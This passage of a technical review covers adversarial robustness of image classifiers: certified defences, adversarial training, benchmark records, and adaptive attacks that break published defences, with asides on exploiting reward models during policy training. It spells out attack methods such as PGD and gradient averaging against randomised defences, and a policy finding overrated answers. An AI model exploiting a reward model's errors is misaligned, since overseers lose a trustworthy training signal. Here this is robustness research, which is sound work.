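The methods above need access to a network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead treat the classifier as a black box. They add random noise to the input many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the top class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has p_B, the combined answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

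R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. When p_A is at least 0.9, p_B is at most 0.1, and the formula reduces to σ·Φ⁻¹(0.9). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the top class a probability of 90%. With two classes, this classifier's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers the probability to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, the probability is still about 75% at d = 0.3 and reaches 50% at d = 0.64. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

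A tester can only estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the certified radius is at most about 4σ. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 37% at a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 57%.

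### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, including BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table and the ImageNet version of BRONet also trained on synthetic images.

| Network | Pictures | Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
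| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean change of 36/255 spread evenly over them shifts each by about two-thirds of a brightness level out of 255. The maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows every value to shift by 8 levels, which is a Euclidean change of about 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

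At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's 22.4% is also well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019. However, LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, and each takes a single run of the network. Smoothing has improved since 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, reports new best results for Euclidean changes on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

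The results partly support the theories that robustness needs more weights and more data. On a 400-category version of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million weights improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the small dataset. More data has diminishing returns, with each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adding about 5% to certified accuracy in a measurement by Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues.

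### Certificates for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw of weights gives a different network. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), studies probabilistic robustness, the chance that a drawn network is safe against every allowed change to the input. The method draws many networks, checks each with a verifier for ordinary networks and counts the safe ones. By the simplest bound in the paper, 1,060 networks are enough to estimate the chance to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence.

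A Bayesian neural network usually answers by averaging the predictions of many sampled networks. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore also consider decision robustness, which requires only that the averaged prediction is safe. Suppose there are three equally likely networks, each fooled by a different allowed input change. Each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 under the change that fools it and 0.9 everywhere else. None of the three is safe, so probabilistic robustness is zero. But the average never falls below (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7, so the decision is robust. If the same change fooled all three, the average there would be 0.3 and the decision could change.

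Wicker and colleagues calculate bounds that hold without sampling error. They draw sets of weights, put a small box around each, and pass the intervals for both inputs and weights through the network. For decision robustness, they find the worst output for each box separately and then average these outputs. In the example, this gives 0.3 whether or not the blind spots coincide, so the method cannot show any benefit from an ensemble's members having blind spots in different places.

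The computation needed for these certificates grows quickly with the size of the network. For an aircraft collision-avoidance task with small networks, Wicker and colleagues divided the possible situations into 1.8 million regions and certified 74% as safe and 21% as unsafe. On a task with only two kinds of traffic sign, they certified 53.8% of 250 pictures for changes of up to 2/255, using a robustly trained network with 72% clean accuracy. Without robust training, clean accuracy was 98%, but they could not certify any of the pictures.

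Bayesian networks also have weaker certificates than ordinary networks. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, by Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), reports certified accuracy of up to 75% on handwritten digits when each pixel value can change by up to 0.1. Gowal and colleagues had reached almost 98% for the same changes three years earlier, using fixed weights. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) has since tightened the lower bounds on probabilistic robustness.

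Some of these certificates prove that a network stays uncertain when a particular unfamiliar input is changed slightly. In the 2023 study, Wicker and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits, and proved that changes of up to 0.06 could not, on average, push its confidence in any digit above 0.4. They also certified that the traffic-sign network would stay uncertain on 398 of 400 images of random noise.

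### When the policy can write any text

A policy trained against a reward model can produce answers far from any that a tester has certified. In the earlier example of a reward model that wildly overrates one answer in 10,000, a tester could certify the scores of the other 9,999 against small changes, and training could still find the overrated one. Certifying that answer would prove that many similar answers also score too highly. The KL penalty does not keep the policy close to certified answers, because two answers that are both likely under the starting model may have hardly a word in common.

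A Lipschitz bound holds everywhere, so it limits how much the score can differ between any two answers. For text, Brau and colleagues point to work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by the number of token edits. Suppose a reward model's score can change by at most 0.1 per edit. Rewriting 300 tokens could still add 30 points, when a lead of 3 is enough for a predicted preference of 95%. Limiting the possible gain from 300 edits to 3 points would require a bound of 0.01 per edit. But the assumption that small changes don't affect which answer is right often fails for text. Under the tighter bound, changing one digit in the final answer to a sum, or inserting "not" into medical advice, could change the score by at most 0.01, so the better answer would have a predicted preference of at most 50.25%.

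The language models behind reward models also pose an architectural obstacle, because they usually rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

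Certified uncertainty comes closer to what a reward model needs, since it could prove that strange answers keep triggering a warning. But someone has to choose the strange answers first, and each proof covers only a small region around one of them. Salvatore and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier is confident about a vast range of images that look like noise, which suggests that the chosen answers would have to cover a very wide range too.

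## Benchmark evidence on adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, but the networks it produces resist known attacks on far more images than current methods can certify. When each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, interval bounds certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best adversarially trained networks still classify more than 70% correctly under a strong standard attack. A stronger attack could lower the second figure.

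### Gradient attacks

An attack program needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image x, ∇ₓ loss(x, y), which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full limit:

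x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

For a linear model with two classes, this is exactly the worst allowed change. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the direction that is best at the start may become a poor one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π returns any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with the total change to each pixel value limited to 8 levels out of 255. A pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, but it can reverse direction between steps if its gradient changes sign.

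PGD could miss the worst change because it only increases the loss step by step from its starting point. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places but reached almost the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Rare, worse changes that are hard to find could still exist, such as the one that made a network read an eight as a two after a strong attack had failed.

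### Training against the worst change found

Mądry and colleagues define the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over the network's weights w of a maximum over the allowed changes δ:

min over w of E[ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most, and training solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights to reduce that loss. If the largest possible loss on an image is small enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. But projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates this maximum, so a low loss during training does not prove that the network is safe.

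Adversarial training treats the worst input as an ordinary training example, even though the worst input moves whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient at the input where the maximum occurs. Neural networks have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only roughly, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In the experiments, though, the loss on counterexamples fell steadily during training.

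The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Attackers without access to its weights were less successful. The network had 64.2% accuracy on PGD counterexamples made for a second network trained the same way, and 86.0% on those made for a network with the same architecture but ordinary training.

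Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could have made them accurate. This agrees with theories that robustness needs more weights than accuracy does.

Training against FGSM alone takes much less compute but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained this way at 8/255 had 84.9% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. At 4/255, the same method gave 61.6% robust accuracy. A network can apparently learn to resist only the one-step attack, for example by curving its loss surface so that the first gradient points in a useless direction. Adding random noise before the single step means that training fails only at larger perturbations. One such variant had 35.8%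 robust accuracy at 8/255 but 0.0% at 10/255.

The early success of Goodfellow and colleagues warrants some caution, because they tested their network with the same kind of one-step attack they had used in training.

### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced such a setting in a method called TRADES. They start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

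robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong, and boundary error is the share it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. The main TRADES network for CIFAR-10 had 84.9% clean accuracy and, in a later and stronger test, 53.1% robust accuracy. Its natural error was therefore 15.1% and its boundary error 31.8%, which add up to a robust error of 46.9%.

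Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line cut into strips of width ε whose labels alternate between +1 and −1. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has 50% error with or without an attack.

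TRADES has a separate term for each part. With f(x) for the network's output, it minimises

E[ loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of loss(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ ranges over the allowed changes to x. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any difference between the output for a picture and the output for its altered version, and 1/λ sets how much this stability counts.

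One training step, with the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and pixel values between 0 and 1, goes as follows:

1. Take 128 training pictures with their labels.
2. Copy each picture x and add a tiny amount of random noise to get x′. Without the noise, the two outputs would be equal and the gradient in the next step would be zero.
3. Compute the gradient of loss(f(x), f(x′)) with respect to x′, and move every pixel value of x′ by 0.007 in the direction of its sign.
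4. If a pixel value is now more than 0.031 from its original, move it back to that limit.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 ten times in total.
6. Average loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · loss(f(x), f(x′)) over the 128 pictures, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues differs in that it starts x′ at a random point within the limit, uses the loss against the true label in step 3, and trains only on x′ in step 6. Both methods need many extra passes through the network for each update, and Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

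They also measured the trade-off directly by training networks with different values of 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

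### How AutoAttack and RobustBench standardised testing

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences, but their reported robustness was hard to compare because each team chose and tuned its own attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two faults in ordinary PGD that can make a network look robust when it is not.

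One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, since the best size varies from network to network. Another is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This factor almost vanishes when the network is very confident. If the correct class leads its only serious rival by 5 points of score, p is about 0.993 and the factor is 0.007. Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 leaves every answer the same, but the lead becomes 50 and the factor about 10⁻²², which the computer rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow and stops changing the image. Croce and Hein showed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence, whose apparent robustness fell sharply once they divided its scores by a constant.

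AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and, when progress slows, halve the step size and return to the best point found so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score. This difference is divided by the gap between the highest score and scores further down the ranking, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 modified versions of the picture. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network withstands all four attacks.

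Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, applies AutoAttack to published networks. It excludes networks whose predictions involve randomness or an optimisation loop, because a standard attack can easily fail against them even when they are not robust. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found as the "best known robust accuracy".

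Adversarially trained networks have held up fairly well in these re-tests. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 45.8% to 44.0%, and that of Zhang and colleagues' network fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of the list, with between 0% and 1.4%. Newer attacks have lowered the figures for the best adversarially trained networks only slightly further. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a different way of choosing which wrong class to target, which lowered the robust accuracy of three leading networks for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, by at most 0.04 percentage points. RobustBench also lists a certified CIFAR-10 network, whose true robust accuracy must lie between the 32.2% established by proofs and the 32.6% measured by AutoAttack. For an uncertified network, AutoAttack gives only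 an upper limit.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for selected RobustBench entries. After TRADES, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs in 2019, and Gowal and colleagues combined extra photographs with a larger network in 2020. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to make 50 million training pictures. The 2024 entry comes from a study of how robustness depends on scale.

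| Entry | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Unlabelled photographs (2019) | Photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Larger network (2020) | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Diffusion model (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Scaling study (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

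Clean and robust accuracy both rose after 2019, which would be unexpected if the two simply conflicted. More training data explains much of the rise. Gowal and colleagues also trained their 2020 network without the extra photographs, and it reached 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, so the photographs added about 6 points of clean accuracy and 9 points of robust accuracy. With the photographs, moving from a 28-layer network to a wider, 70-layer one added only about 3 points of robust accuracy.

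TRADES can easily use unlabelled data because its second term compares two outputs of the same network and needs no label. The gains from additional data are also consistent with the theoretical result of Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one.

Without enough data, adversarial training overfits badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical run on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell substantially as training continued. This decline is called robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues (2020) found that stopping training near the peak was a strong remedy. Their RobustBench entry has 53.4% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES, though with a wider network.

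Synthetic images reduce overfitting because the network sees few examples more than once. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports training one network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images, without early stopping. With real images alone, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under forty-step PGD. With 90% synthetic images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. With synthetic images alone, robust accuracy was 73.6%.

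### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more pictures would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and varied the quality of the pictures. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic pictures, one of these formulas reduces to

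loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. More weights shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects E.

The formulas predicted that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about 1 percentage point more than the larger network. With more computation, they reached the 73.7% in the table.

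The longer-range predictions are that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong in its details. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method.

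Bartoldson and colleagues then examined whether the pictures themselves could explain the predicted limit. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images, tried to name the object in each of these altered pictures. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered picture of a horse.

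Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.5%, close to the plateau in the formulas. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and human accuracy is 96.5%, so a gap of 17 points remains.

The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. All three human raters belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. Some pictures were also hard to classify even before they were altered. The raters were about 64% accurate on the altered pictures and roughly 89% accurate on the unaltered versions, so they would have missed around 300 pictures without any attack, nearly a third of the errors behind the 90.5% figure. The remaining errors still show that a change of 8/255 can alter the right answer, contrary to the assumption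 behind the threat model.

This affects training as well as testing, because adversarial training keeps the original label on the altered picture. If the picture has changed category, the network learns a wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that training attacks produce such pictures too. Adversarially training a reward model requires at least as much care, since a small edit can change how good an answer is.

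### Whether later work has moved the record

As of April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first on RobustBench, with 73.7% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which changes the functions inside that network, had appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.3% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that replaced the new functions with smoother ones when computing gradients reduced this to 73.1%. An adaptive attack also reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 44.8% to 42.3% according to RobustBench.

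Wu and colleagues have a better claim to a new record. After 10,000 passes through the data, their largest network reached 95.8% accuracy on clean images and 75.0% under AutoAttack. It is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another, whereas most earlier record-holders were convolutional networks. RobustBench's April 2026 list does not include it, so it has had less outside scrutiny than the entries above.

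*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a still higher figure, 76.6%, for a network that uses randomness and no adversarial training. The researchers used the version of AutoAttack designed for random defences and averaged gradients over 20 random draws at each step. This test differs from the one used for the table, and randomised defences have a poor history. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes how defences that clean up images with a diffusion model failed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. It would be premature to treat 76.6% as the record until attackers have tested this defence as thoroughly.

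Even on the most favourable reading of the comparable results, robust accuracy on 32×32-pixel images has risen by only about 4 percentage points since 2023.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust network but not that of an ordinary network of the same kind. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 186 robust networks from RobustBench and looked for the published clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture or, if there was none, a related one. Bunzel found matches for 184 networks, 94 of them approximate. The table gives the robust networks' average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

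| Pictures and allowed change | Robust networks | Gap with all matches | Gap with exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The 17.5-point gap for CIFAR-100 is probably too large. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 network, with 75.1% clean accuracy, is 20.2 points below its approximate match, which implies 95.3% for the match. But VanillaBench gives 95.3% for that architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A comparable network has 80.8% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than 6 points. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more trustworthy, although only ten networks had an exact match.

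These averages also include many older networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in VanillaBench, MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Bunzel takes the robust figure from AutoAttack, without the later correction to 73.1%. MeanSparse's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier (99.5%), but less than 2 points below that of a related architecture (95.3%).

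This comparison may also favour recent robust networks, because many were trained on millions of synthetic pictures and the ordinary networks were not. Wu and colleagues' network, at 95.8% accuracy, outperforms several of the ordinary networks. Training an ordinary network on the same synthetic pictures would better measure how much robustness reduces accuracy.

### Attacks of a kind not used in training

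All the figures so far come from tests where the attacker makes the same kind of change that was used in training. Robustness often declines quickly against other changes, including larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robust accuracy at that size was at least 89% in all their tests, but it fell sharply just above 0.3.

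A network's robustness depends on the kind of change an attacker makes to an image as well as the size of that change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who may alter only 20 of the 1,024 pixels but can give those any colour. A large network trained against small Euclidean changes kept 7.5% accuracy under this attack, below the 10% expected from guessing. A smaller network trained against changes to a limited number of pixels kept 34.8%. Training against the kind of change the attacker used therefore helped more than a larger network did, but even the smaller network misclassified most images.

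Talluri reports a similar weakness across several measures of distance. For leading networks on RobustBench, robust accuracy averaged over kinds of attack was 23.5 points higher than robust accuracy under the worst kind. An attacker can choose the worst kind, so the average overstates security.

MultiRobustBench (Dai and colleagues, 2023), the widest comparison that Talluri reviews, tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging combination for each network, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for networks that did well on average. This may be partly because the strongest settings allow large changes. But a policy trained against a reward model is also not limited to particular kinds of change, so a developer who adversarially trains the reward model on a few kinds cannot assume that it will resist the rest.

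## Architectural choices on benchmarks and under adaptive attack

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that "architectural decisions" might help against counterexamples, but did not say which ones. Researchers have since claimed that a network's structure can make it robust even after ordinary training, and that some structures gain more than others from adversarial training. Apart from designs with proofs of robustness, such as Lipschitz-bounded networks, most architectures that were supposed to be robust by themselves have failed once attackers adapted to them. The second claim has held up better, although the gains are modest unless the network also gets larger.

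### Early designs

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early attempt at a robust architecture in 2014 with radial basis function networks, but none was both robust and accurate. In the same year, Gu and Rigazio proposed the deep contractive network, which adds a training penalty for each layer whose output changes a lot when its input changes slightly. The penalty applies only around the training examples, so it gives no guarantee for other inputs.

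Buckman and colleagues published thermometer encoding in 2018 to test the idea that networks have counterexamples because they are too linear. The method replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so tiny changes no longer add up smoothly. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Buckman and colleagues reported 50% robust accuracy with ordinary training and, with adversarial training, 80%, which would still be a record.

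In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. In the same study, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which does not use the encoding, kept 47% accuracy.

### How a network can hide its gradient

A gradient-based attack can fail because no counterexample is nearby, or because one is nearby but the gradient does not lead to it. Athalye and colleagues call the second case obfuscated gradients when the defence's design causes it, and they describe three forms.

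Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the network contains a step function, as with thermometer encoding. A step function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so its gradient wrongly implies that small changes have no effect. The attackers ran the real network forwards but computed the gradient as if each step were a ramp. This gradient was slightly inaccurate but good enough to find counterexamples.

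Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as running a network repeatedly to clean up an image before classifying it. Over 100 repetitions, a gradient that shrinks by 10% each time falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, and one that grows by 10% each time ends up almost 14,000 times as large. PixelDefend, which cleans images this way, had a reported accuracy of 46%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the cleaning step with a simple approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%.

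Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, which makes the gradient different on every run. The remedy is to attack the average output. If t is a random change that the defence makes to the input x, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

so the attacker can compute the gradient for k random draws and average the results. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only 0.3 and has the wrong sign less than once in a thousand times.

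One defence resized each image at random and padded it with blank pixels. Its designers thought that attacking all the random choices at once would be computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. An attack that averaged over random draws reduced accuracy to zero, even when success required fooling the network ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off random parts of the network, and averaging over ten draws was enough to reduce its accuracy to zero.

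Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attackers but without proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The remaining two were both forms of adversarial training.

The study also lists five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
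- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds counterexamples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not make the attack more successful.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that these signs do not reveal every case of hidden gradients, although many later papers treated their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Adversarial training can also hide gradients. Talluri describes work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES did so for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on the second term of its loss.

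Hidden gradients would protect a reward model even less than they protect a classifier. Policy training uses only the scores, not their gradients with respect to the text, and random noise in the scores averages out over many answers.

### Thirteen defences re-tested in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen of these defences and found every one less robust than claimed. The table shows those that changed the network's structure or combined several outputs. All figures are for CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

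| Defence | What it does | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest tenth of each layer's values | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Same | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% | Under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | Trains networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
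| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Same | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | Averages the answers for blends with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |

k-Winners-Take-All is meant to make the gradient useless to an attacker. Changing an image by less than 0.1% can alter which values each layer keeps, so the output changes abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the average slope around each image, which they estimated from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies.

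The diverse ensemble had no obvious way of hiding its gradient, but its designers had stopped their attacks too early. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated several times, found counterexamples for the remaining images. Training the networks to differ had apparently not stopped one altered image from fooling them together. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) later found that ensembles based on error-correcting output codes could be more robust than ordinary ensembles, but also observed that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

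Some of these designs made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone had over 40%. Thermometer encoding had a similar effect. Adversarial training depends on finding input changes that cause errors. When a design obscures the network's gradient, those changes are harder to find, so the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

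Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with agents built on language models. One agent broke 75% of simplified, homework-style defences but only 13% of real ones, while another broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents would probably break more.

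### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

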